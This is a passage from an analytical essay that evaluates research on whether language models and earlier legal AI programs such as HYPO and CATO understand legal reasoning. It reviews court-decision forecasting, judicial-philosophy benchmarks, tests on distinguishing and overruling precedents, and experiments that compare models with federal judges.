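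Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might word its account of the facts to fit the result it preferred. They thought the danger was limited, because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already found and the parties rarely dispute them by that stage. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of slanted wording, but a weaker one against the objection that a court includes the facts it considers relevant, and that choosing them is part of deciding.

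Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed separate names for three tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. In outcome identification, a program extracts the result from a complete judgment, which is useful for compiling statistics. In categorisation, a program reads part of a judgment with the result removed and matches it to a result, as the 2016 program did. In forecasting, a program predicts the result using only material that existed before the court decided.

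Models score much lower when they are given only facts available before the judgment. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues, used the summaries that the Strasbourg court publishes soon after it receives a complaint. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) report that the best model in that project scored 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts available beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. They also reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, some with accuracies as high as 99%. Only 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and those reported accuracies between 56% and 79%.

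So the near-perfect scores were mostly evidence about how judges write. Forecasting is harder, and a good forecast would be more impressive, but most of these systems were too simple to be much evidence of what an LLM can do.

### GPT-5.4 and recent free-speech cases

LLMs pose a further problem because their training data may include the judgments they are tested on. This is called contamination, and it means a model can give the right result from memory. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found in early trials that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially famous ones. They therefore chose 30 judgments on freedom of expression that the Court had published from April 2025 onwards. They tested GPT-5.4, whose training data ran to 31 August 2025, so roughly half of the cases could still have been in it.

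GPT-5.4 received the facts and the national law as they appeared in the judgment, along with a list of the precedents the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. Although the cases were recent, the task was closer to categorisation than to forecasting, because the Court had written the account of the facts and picked out the relevant precedents.

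The researchers scored 22 of the cases. The Court had found a violation in 17 of them, so answering "violation" every time would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 got 18 right, or 82%, with minimal instructions. It got 17 right both when the researchers gave it an expert's step-by-step method and when it first worked out a method from the Court's official guide. Getting one more case right than the constant answer of "violation" could easily be luck. The 2016 program's 79% was the better result relative to guessing, which would have been right only 50% of the time in its test.

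These numbers also suggest that contamination helped GPT-5.4 very little. If it had memorized half the outcomes, it should have beaten the constant answer comfortably. It made the same wrong prediction in *Tergek v. Türkiye* under all three sets of instructions, even though the Court decided that case in April 2025, four months before the training data ended.

Tergek was in prison for membership of a group that the Turkish authorities call a terrorist organisation. His wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, which he said were about physiotherapy for an injured ankle and a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them without examining their contents. GPT-5.4 argued each time that a blanket refusal was disproportionate and that somebody should have looked at the pages. The Strasbourg court found no violation, reasoning that books and periodicals are checked before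 publication, whereas printouts are not, and that staff who had to read large volumes of them for hidden messages would be overwhelmed.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the Court drew on tacit knowledge of what makes a prison workable, and that the model missed it. But some of this knowledge was explicit in the facts given to GPT-5.4, which included a statement by Turkey's Constitutional Court that inspecting photocopies would place an unreasonable burden on prisons. None of the three assessments addresses that argument. This counts against the model on the third sign, a grasp of what a rule is for, because its assessments include no reason why a prison might prefer a general rule to checking each page. Still, many human rights lawyers would find its conclusion respectable, and, as Raina and colleagues insist, a wrong forecast is not necessarily bad legal reasoning.

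The same case raises doubts about whether the model's stated reasons determined its decision. Under the expert's four-step method, the judge asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. If the interference was unlawful, the applicant wins and the analysis stops. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness, but still went through the remaining steps.

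The expert's instructions, as printed in the paper, also reverse the outcomes of the last step by telling the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4 found the measure unnecessary and predicted a violation, contrary to the printed instructions. Either the reversal is a misprint that wasn't in the model's prompt, or the model applied Convention law instead of following its instructions. The second possibility would count in the model's favour, but the published text doesn't show which is right.

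### How students and models graded the reasoning

Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the Court's reasoning and graded how thoroughly the model had handled each step, from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.95 with minimal instructions, 4.22 with the official guide and 4.45 with the expert's method. Three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded the same work after the researchers told them it came from law students. They ranked the instructions in the same order but gave slightly lower grades.

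Raina and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was complete in structure but shallow in substance. It was clearly complete in structure, since GPT-5.4 went through nearly all of the four steps even without being told what they were. The evidence that it was shallow comes more from close readings, like the one of *Tergek*, than from the grades, which averaged above 4 out of 5. Both the graders and the model were working at a level where the remaining faults are hard to capture in a number.

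Better reasoning was not associated with better predictions. Assessments that reached the Court's result averaged 4.27 for thoroughness, and those that missed it averaged 4.20. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning, because the sample was small and almost all the grades were high, leaving little room for a correlation to appear.

The model graders agreed with each other more than the students did, but their marks only loosely followed the students' average. Raina and colleagues warn against replacing human graders with models, and that warning seems wise. But the same bunching affects the comparison with the students' average. The students usually gave marks within a point of one another and hardly agreed beyond chance on the exact marks, so no grader, human or machine, could have followed their average very closely.

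All of these grades apply only to the assessment that GPT-5.4 displayed. The model also produced about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of reasoning per case that OpenAI charges for but does not show. A grader can therefore judge whether the displayed reasons are good, but not whether they led the model to its result.

### Recognising a judge's philosophy

Knowing the judge can also help a forecaster. In Fuller's example of a truck on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles, a judge who has always stuck to the words of a statute will probably call the truck a vehicle and keep it out, while one who usually asks what a law is for may let it in. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a test of whether models can recognise such habits and use them.

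One dataset contains 489 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between December 2005 and June 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. A law professor helped design fourteen questions about judicial philosophy, such as whether an opinion follows a law's text or its purpose, whether it treats the meaning of the Constitution as fixed or evolving, and whether it defers to the government. Three people with legal training each answered all fourteen questions for both opinions in 110 of the cases, choosing one side, the other, or "unknown". This produced 9,240 labels.

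Ten models from five companies agreed with the human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Any two annotators gave the same label about 69% of the time. On the five clearest questions, which included text versus purpose, the annotators agreed with each other between 76% and 81% of the time, and the models agreed with them between 75% and 79% of the time. Whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality was much harder to judge, and agreement dropped to about 51% among the annotators and 48% between the models and the annotators.

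Zheng and colleagues take this to suggest that models can understand legal philosophy as law-trained people do. Their view has some support if, as Strevens proposes, grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it. But recognising a legal philosophy is easier than using one. Justices often state their method in Supreme Court opinions, and a reader who sees a justice spend half a page on dictionary definitions can label the opinion without being able to say when a dictionary is the wrong source to use.

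There is also modest evidence of the fourth sign, recognition of what the materials leave unsettled. Every model answered "unknown" more often when the three annotators had disagreed than when they had agreed. The models had no access to the annotators' answers, so they must have been responding to something in the opinions.

### What a profile adds, and what memory explains

In the second part of LePhilBench, a model predicts how a justice answered a yes-or-no legal question. The model first labels the justice's earlier opinions, and the researchers average the labels into a profile of fourteen numbers. The model then receives this profile, the facts of a later case and the question, but not the justice's name.

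For comparison, the researchers also ran the test without profiles. In every case, the majority's author and the dissenter gave opposite answers. Without a profile, the model gets the same input for both justices, so whenever it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. It will therefore score 50% however much law it knows, and any reliable improvement on that has to come from the profile. The averages for the ten models were as follows.

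| | Right about the majority's author | Right about the dissenter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With a profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The first row shows that models with no information about the judge sided with the majority about 91% of the time. This looks like remarkable legal skill, since always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched the majority only 57% of the time. Medvedeva and McBride report that systems forecasting the Supreme Court from some 240 expert-coded variables reached about 70%. The justices also disagreed on every case in LePhilBench.

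Memory is a more likely explanation. The latest case dates from June 2025 and the models came out in 2026, so their training data probably included discussion of most of these decisions in newspapers and law reviews. The models were instructed not to use information about the actual outcome, but a model may be unable to set aside what it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues write that without a profile the models "mostly recall" the Court's judgment. Larger models sided with the majority more often than smaller ones from the same company (97% for Claude Opus 5 against 91% for Claude Sonnet 5, for example). Memory could explain this difference, since larger models tend to retain more, but so could skill.

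A third explanation is that the models know which way the Court has leaned in recent years and guess accordingly. Only a test on cases decided after the models' training ended could separate these explanations, and LePhilBench has no cases that clearly qualify. Until someone runs that test, the 91% is not evidence that the models can work out what the law requires.

The improvement from 50% to 61.7% is better evidence, because memory of the outcome alone can't produce it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a meaningless profile might have made the models side with the majority less often, but it would have done so equally for both justices and left the overall score at 50%. Instead, a dissenter's profile moved the models away from the majority's answer about four times as much as the profile of the majority's author did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have strong potential to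 apply legal philosophy as legal professionals do.

The results don't fully support that claim. Only 15 justices wrote opinions in the collection, and a profile of fourteen numbers may be enough to identify one of them. A model that recognised a justice from the profile could simply recall how she voted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may still be identifiable with the name hidden, and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases and invented profiles.

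The models could also have used the justices' politics as a shortcut. One of the fourteen questions asks whether an opinion leans towards American conservatism or liberalism. Without it, the profiles still improved accuracy by about 10 points, so the models didn't depend on that question. But in the United States, views about equality, government power and the Constitution tend to track political views, so the other thirteen answers would still reveal most justices' politics. A model needs some knowledge of law, but little understanding of jurisprudence, to predict that a liberal justice will give the liberal answer.

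Even with a judge's profile, the models were wrong about most dissenters, giving the majority's answer about 59% of the time. This suggests that memorized information often outweighed the profile. The models also differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71% overall, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest, scored 51.5%, which is hardly distinguishable from having no profile.

### Forecasting a decision and making one

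Even a model that passed every test of this kind would be doing a different task from a judge. COHUBICOL's *Medvedeva defends her PhD on Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decision* (2022) reports that Medvedeva, who built a public website forecasting Strasbourg judgments, argues in her dissertation against replacing judges with algorithms and regards predicting decisions and making them as very different processes.

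A forecaster may take into account things that a judge may not. Medvedeva and McBride mention a system that improved its forecasts by using the weather and trends in the news. If the weather does affect judges, a forecaster should include it, but a judge who relied on it would be doing something wrong and could not cite it in her reasons. A perfect forecaster would also have to reproduce the prejudices and mistakes that judges are supposed to try to avoid.

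Forecasting systems also learn from past decisions, so they have the least relevant data when a court has to extend the law, as with the electric scooter in the park. Medvedeva and McBride worry that the law might stagnate if judges began to follow such systems. They note that lawyers forecast more cautiously. A lawyer usually warns a client that the court may not believe the client's story, or that the law may change, and explains which legal points are likely to decide the result.

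Matching the result is a strange measure of whether someone understands adjudication, because by that measure every dissenting justice in the 489 cases was wrong. In Korematsu (1944), it would count a forecaster who predicted a government win as right and the three dissenting justices as wrong. Accurate forecasts could still benefit litigants, for instance by helping them settle a hopeless case early, and legal knowledge surely helps with forecasting.

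## Comparing a new dispute with precedents

A forecaster can treat an old case as one more data point, but a lawyer who cites it has to argue that it should govern the new dispute. Suppose a court let a disabled visitor's mobility scooter into the park last year. The rider of the electric scooter will argue that his machine is just as slow and quiet. The council will reply that the disabled visitor couldn't have enjoyed the park without her scooter, whereas he can walk. Lawyers call this "distinguishing" the precedent. Ashley (1987), in *Distinguishing*, describes it as a search for factual differences that connect to a reason for treating the cases differently. A difference in the scooters' colour wouldn't count, because nobody could give a reason why it should matter.

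### HYPO and the leaked secret

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, then at the University of Massachusetts, built a program called HYPO that constructs arguments of this kind about trade secrets. A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable to a business, such as a product design. The business can sue a competitor that obtains it improperly or breaks a promise to keep it confidential.

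In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) explain that HYPO compares cases along "dimensions", scales on which a change in the facts makes one side stronger or weaker. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. Ashley and Rissland illustrate this dimension with a dispute based on a real case, in which Crown Industries accused Kawneer of copying its hydraulic power pack for automatic doors. Crown had already revealed the design to a few outsiders.

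HYPO first generates an argument for Kawneer, citing *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had also told outsiders its secrets and lost. Its response for Crown is that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, and it cites *Data General*, where the plaintiff had told 6,000 and still won. Its rebuttal for Kawneer is that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's had not. HYPO then suggests a hypothetical in which Crown's outsiders had made the same agreement, which would make *Data General* the closest precedent and greatly improve Crown's position.

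This is close to the test of altered cases, such as the ambulance with no patient, except that HYPO proposes the alteration. HYPO doesn't pick a winner. Ashley and Rissland thought that in arguments from precedent "there seldom is one right answer". The court that decided the real dispute relied on *Midland-Ross*, which HYPO had selected for the defendant.

### One trade-secret dispute, factor by factor

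Ashley later worked with Vincent Aleven at the University of Pittsburgh on CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from cases. CATO replaces HYPO's scales with factors, types of fact that strengthen one side's position and are either present or absent. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) works through a dispute called *Motorola* and two precedents.

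| Factor | Helps | *Motorola* (new dispute) | *Aries* (plaintiff won) | *Eaton* (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant agreed not to disclose the information | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant bribed plaintiff's employees to change jobs | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| The two products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |
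| The agreement did not specify what was secret | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defendant developed its information independently | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competitors already knew the information | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff told outsiders the secret | Defendant | Yes | No | No |
| Anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart | Defendant | No | No | Yes |

The plaintiff in *Motorola* will cite *Aries*, because both plaintiffs had a confidentiality agreement and took security measures. The defendant can distinguish *Aries* by pointing out that the products there were identical and that none of the defendant's four strengths in *Motorola* was present. The defendant can also cite *Eaton*, where the plaintiff had the same two strengths and the defendant had three of the four.

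Now the plaintiff has to distinguish *Eaton*. The lists differ in three places, but only two of the differences help the plaintiff. The *Motorola* defendant can't argue, as the *Eaton* defendant could, that anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart. The *Motorola* plaintiff can also complain of a bribe, which the *Eaton* plaintiff couldn't. The third difference is that the *Motorola* plaintiff told outsiders the secret, which makes its position worse than that of the losing plaintiff in *Eaton*.

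Students who worked on this problem argued that the first distinction hardly matters. If competitors already know the information, it doesn't help the plaintiff much that they couldn't also have learned it from the product. Both facts concern whether outsiders know the information or can get it, and the defendant in *Motorola* is already strong on that point.

A later version of CATO could make this kind of argument itself. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes a "factor hierarchy" that captures why similarities and differences matter. It links each factor to broader legal concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and those concerns to the issues a court must decide. To downplay a difference, an arguer looks at the case that lacks the factor and finds another factor there that serves the same concern.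 To emphasise the difference, the arguer looks for a concern that nothing else in that case serves. Sometimes both are possible. For example, the plaintiff can argue narrowly that nobody could learn the secret from the product, and the defendant can reply more broadly that the information wasn't secret anyway.

The bribe is harder to downplay because it suggests that the defendant used improper means, and nothing on *Eaton*'s list suggests that. The students instead questioned whether the facts amounted to a bribe at all. The case summary reported that the employees had received "substantial salaries and bonuses" when they moved, and the students argued that a firm may pay well simply because it wants skilled workers. In CATO, whoever enters the factors decides whether the facts amount to a bribe.

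### Does CATO understand its own arguments?

Aleven and Ashley tested the 1995 version of CATO with 17 first-semester law students. They submitted CATO's answers along with the students' to graders who did not know that a program had written some of them. On the final exam's argument questions, CATO earned 78% of the marks, the two groups of students averaged 41% and 46%, and no student scored higher than CATO. Aleven and Ashley acknowledge that CATO's answers may have been easier to follow because they were better organised, or even because they were printed.

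CATO also shows one sign of understanding more clearly than any language model does. The reasons it gives are the ones that produced its result, because it prints the comparison it made. But its designers wrote that it had no usable knowledge of what the factors mean or why they matter. They imagined someone answering a bad analogy with "So what if the plaintiffs in both cases had blue eyes?" If a designer had entered blue eyes as a factor favouring plaintiffs, CATO would have argued from it as it does from any other factor. The hierarchy fills part of this gap, for example by connecting security measures to secrecy. But people drew those connections, and the program cannot detect when one is wrong or missing.

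One of the students did something CATO could not. He noticed that the *Motorola* plaintiff had taken security measures and yet had told outsiders its secret. He reasoned that the only point of security measures is to keep information secret, so they should be irrelevant once the secret is out, and the defendant should win every such case. His tutor asked how he would test that. He searched CATO's database of 45 cases and was surprised to find some that didn't fit, so he refined the theory. His first version was wrong, but he had derived it from what security measures are for, and he knew what would count against it.

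Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, argued more generally that computers could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the normative principle that links or separates two cases. He limited this claim to the technology of the time, and it seems right about HYPO and the first CATO. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, added that some analogies depend on everyday knowledge that factors do not capture. They expected programs to remain unable to make such analogies in novel situations.

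That prediction looks weaker now, since LLMs learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. An LLM can explain why a generous salary might not be a bribe, even though no designer entered the explanation. The doubt about LLMs is whether they can reliably work through the structure of factors and concerns, which a conventional program like CATO handles easily.

### Reasoning models on CATO's structure

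In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), including Ashley, tested this on six models released in mid-2025. For each of three tasks, they generated 253 pairs of artificial trade-secret cases, with four factors per case. A conventional program worked out the correct answers by applying fixed rules. The models received the factors as short labels, along with definitions and a worked example.

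The first task was to list every distinction, meaning every difference that makes the precedent a poorer guide to the new dispute. In the second, a model received the hierarchy and one distinction, and had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and whether a lawyer could downplay it. The answer depends partly on whether links in the hierarchy are strong or weak, because a factor's weak support for a concern does not count if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to that concern. The third task combined the first two, and the model had to list every "significant" distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and cannot downplay.

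A list scored zero if it left out one distinction or included one too many. On the second task, an answer scored zero unless both parts were right.

| Model | Listing distinctions | Tracing one through the hierarchy | Listing all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
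| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

The results in the middle column may be less impressive than they look. The printed prompt requires only a true-or-false answer on whether the distinction is significant. If that was the whole task, random guessing would have been right about half the time.

Part of the fall in the last column comes from the scoring, which requires a model to get every distinction right. The one pair that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail had four distinctions. Qwen3 with reasoning judged individual distinctions correctly 79% of the time, so it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. For GPT-5 the same calculation gives about 72%, far above its actual 23%. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have,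 it gives about 52%. The estimate is rough, since the distinctions in the second task may have been easier than average. But it suggests that GPT-5 had trouble managing the whole comparison, while Qwen3 mostly had trouble with the individual steps.

The paper's title refers to the finding that models tended to reason for longer when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on its wrong answers and 3,081 on its right ones. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but in their figures Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned for slightly longer on its right answers in both of the harder tasks. Harder pairs probably take longer and cause more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers less accurate. Results from the two versions of Qwen3 suggest that reasoning helps a lot.

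### What a wrong answer proves

A model that fails this test has broken the rules in its prompt, which isn't quite the same as misunderstanding precedent. The program that produced the correct answers scores 100% by definition, but nobody would say it understands trade secrets. No lawyers took the test, so it is unclear how many of them could produce a perfect list from a diagram full of labels.

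One error shows how far the rules can depart from legal judgment. In a pair where the defendant had won the precedent, gpt-oss-120b classified the identical products in the new dispute as a significant distinction. This was wrong under the answer key because the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get at the plaintiff's information. Those techniques also support a finding of improper means, so the new plaintiff was no better off on that issue. The model's answer wrongly stated that the precedent contained no such support.

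That was a mistake, but the model's conclusion is easy to defend. Identical products also suggest that the defendant used the information, and the model found nothing in the precedent that suggested use. A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly raise the difference. The only reason it doesn't count as significant is that, under the formal rule, a difference that a lawyer can downplay on one concern isn't significant on any concern.

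The paper is also inconsistent about the rule for downplaying. The prompt tells the model to look for a substitute factor in the case that lacks the distinguishing factor, but in the appendix's worked example, the search is in the case that has the distinguishing factor. Both versions give the same result in that example, though they wouldn't always.

Lawyers may not use anything like a hierarchy to compare cases. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that legal analogy begins with a perception of similarity, which depends on the lawyer's knowledge, training and experience. If so, a model could do badly with a hierarchy and still recognise a good precedent.

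Zhang and colleagues have a partial answer. A model may appear to reason well in ordinary legal writing because it can adapt an argument from its training data, and artificial cases remove much of that help. A lawyer who sees a similarity at once must also defend it when the other side distinguishes the case, and that involves tracing which facts bear on which concerns. The low scores are therefore fair evidence that these models could not reliably trace many such connections in one go. They are weaker evidence about whether the models grasped why secrecy or improper means should matter, because the test supplied those connections. They also apply only to models from 2025.

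### Recognising an overruled precedent

However similar a precedent is, a lawyer can't rely on it if a later court has overruled it (declared that courts should no longer follow it). *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether five models could recognise overrulings in 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. Each model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name the case or cases it overruled. In every pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly said it was overruling the earlier case.

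Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 73.31%, and GPT-5 got 71.19%. An incomplete answer counted as wrong. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier decisions, so a model that named only one of them got no credit. Models also made errors by naming a case that the opinion only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it.

Qwen3, which had scored highest on the combined trade-secrets task, was right only 2% of the time. Such a low score suggests that it failed to process the long document or follow the instructions, rather than that it lacked legal knowledge. GPT-5 did much better on decisions since 1954 (82%) than on those from before 1882 (35%). The researchers attribute the gap to archaic legal language, but memorization could explain some of it, since commentators have probably written more about modern decisions. The early group also contained only 17 pairs.

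The researchers then asked the models directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always "true". GPT-5 was right in 178 of the 236 pairs but answered "false" in 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only 100 and answered "unknown" in 131. When asked an open question, it had correctly named the overruled cases in 173 pairs, so in at least 73 of those it failed to confirm an overruling it had already identified. Zhang and colleagues consider it desirable for a legal AI system to answer "unknown" sometimes. But the opinions settled this question, so these answers do not show the fourth sign of understanding, which is recognizing what the materials leave unsettled.

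When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time. A model only needs to compare the dates to answer this, because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet. The researchers take the contrast as evidence that models rely on shallow heuristics instead of legal comprehension. That seems too harsh a reading of the reversed question alone, since a lawyer would also check the dates and stop there. The result provides no evidence about whether a model can follow the opinion.

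A better reason for doubt is that a model might apply the same rule only when prompted to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 92% of the reversed questions correctly. But when the researchers asked which case *Garland v. Washington* overruled in 1914, it named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court didn't decide until 1925.

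## Language models and federal judges given the same disputes

The trade-secret tests measured models against an answer key. Researchers can also compare models with judges by giving a model the case file that judges worked through in an earlier experiment. In these experiments, different judges receive slightly different versions of one dispute. If their rulings differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the altered fact caused the difference, regardless of the reasons the judges wrote. The example of the ambulance with and without a patient used the same method, which here is applied to people as well as machines.

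### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The case was a real one about war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but the briefs were fictitious and focused on a single, easily understood issue of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether an earlier decision supported or went against the lower court's ruling, and whether the file portrayed a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The differences between the two defendants had no legal relevance.

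The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention what the defendant was like.

Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, the reverse of the judges' decisions.

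In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the students had. They called the model "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

Only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so a gap of 45 percentage points would amount to about seven judges. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 points. With so few judges, a precedent effect of 20 or 30 points could also have gone undetected.

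Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could give it little weight without ignoring the law, and a model that followed it closely may have been too deferential. This makes it hard to say whether GPT-4o's response to the precedent was better or worse than the judges'. It is easier to defend the defendant's character having no effect on GPT-4o's decisions, since the study was designed so that his character had nothing to do with the legal issue.

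Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, infers that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish that, because training could make a model formalist even if its architecture allowed other approaches.

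The experiment gives little support to the summary's further suggestion that GPT-4o lacks a judge's sense of when following precedent would be unjust. It is hard to see what purpose of the law of war crimes would favour a likeable defendant over an unpleasant one. Ignoring his character is more like ignoring a truck's colour when applying a ban on vehicles in the park than like applying the ban to an ambulance. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could ignore one kind of irrelevant fact, but it hardly tests whether GPT-4o understood the purpose of a rule.

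### A car accident between two states

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute, a fictitious case about a car accident. The judges had to determine whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident happened in one state and both drivers lived in the other.

The method for choosing which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

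Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. This conflicts with the first experiment, in which the influence of sympathy made the judges look very different from GPT-4o. Klerman and Spamann's experiment was larger, and they had registered their plan in advance. The results may differ because a war-crimes defendant arouses stronger feelings than a motorist. Either way, the two experiments do not establish that federal judges favor sympathetic parties.

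Posner and Saran repeated the accident case with newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports how often each model reached the legally correct result.

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
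| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, also reports that GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so only slightly more than half the time, a record it compares to a coin toss.

That comparison may be wrong, because a perfectly consistent judge can still score 50%. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would get that score by being right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version. So would a judge who always awarded full compensation, although one state's law capped it, because the cap properly applied in half the versions.

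In a summary published in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann report that the judges in their experiment who were given the South Dakota standard tended to apply the place-of-accident rule anyway. They also detected some bias towards plaintiffs. In a 2021 version of their paper, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

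These habits don't deserve equal respect. A judge who won't limit an injured person's compensation may be acting on a view about fairness. But the place-of-accident rule is no fairer to the parties than the standard that replaced it in South Dakota. Judges who still used the old rule there probably made a mistake or preferred an easy rule to a vague one.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an "error", a definition they took from Klerman and Spamann. They acknowledge that this can be unfair to judges, because a standard gives a judge discretion and a ruling that looks inconsistent may be a deliberate attempt to avoid a bad result. This defence works for South Dakota's standard but not for Wyoming's rule, which names the state whose law applies.

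GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence of the first sign of understanding, which is answering correctly when a dispute is altered. Its answer changed when the court or the place of the accident changed, and stayed the same when only the parties' appeal to sympathy changed. The experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data, since versions of it had been public for years. But GPT-4.1 also came out after publication and scored only 50%, so having the paper in the training data was probably not enough to produce a perfect score.

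The same score is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5 understands the standard. A model that had memorised the rule "apply the law of the state where both parties live" for car accidents would do perfectly in South Dakota. The compliance score also doesn't record whether GPT-5 noticed that the standard left any room for argument. It would help to alter the case so that the parties disagreed about which speed limit the driver should have obeyed. The place of the accident would then matter much more, because drivers have to follow the limit on the road they are using. A model that understood the standard should be able to recognise why the answer might change.

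### Law or justice, as instructed

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) put the law in clear conflict with justice, which neither experiment above did. Its six experiments used short written cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions, but the AI decisions came from only three models, and running a model repeatedly does not add more deciders.

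The humans balanced legal rules against justice. In the park example, someone who generally enforces the ban on vehicles would become more willing to excuse an ambulance as the emergency grew more serious. The models, however, largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice.

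Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, in contrast to their effect on the humans. The models became somewhat less formalist when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the case, but they remained far more rigid than people.

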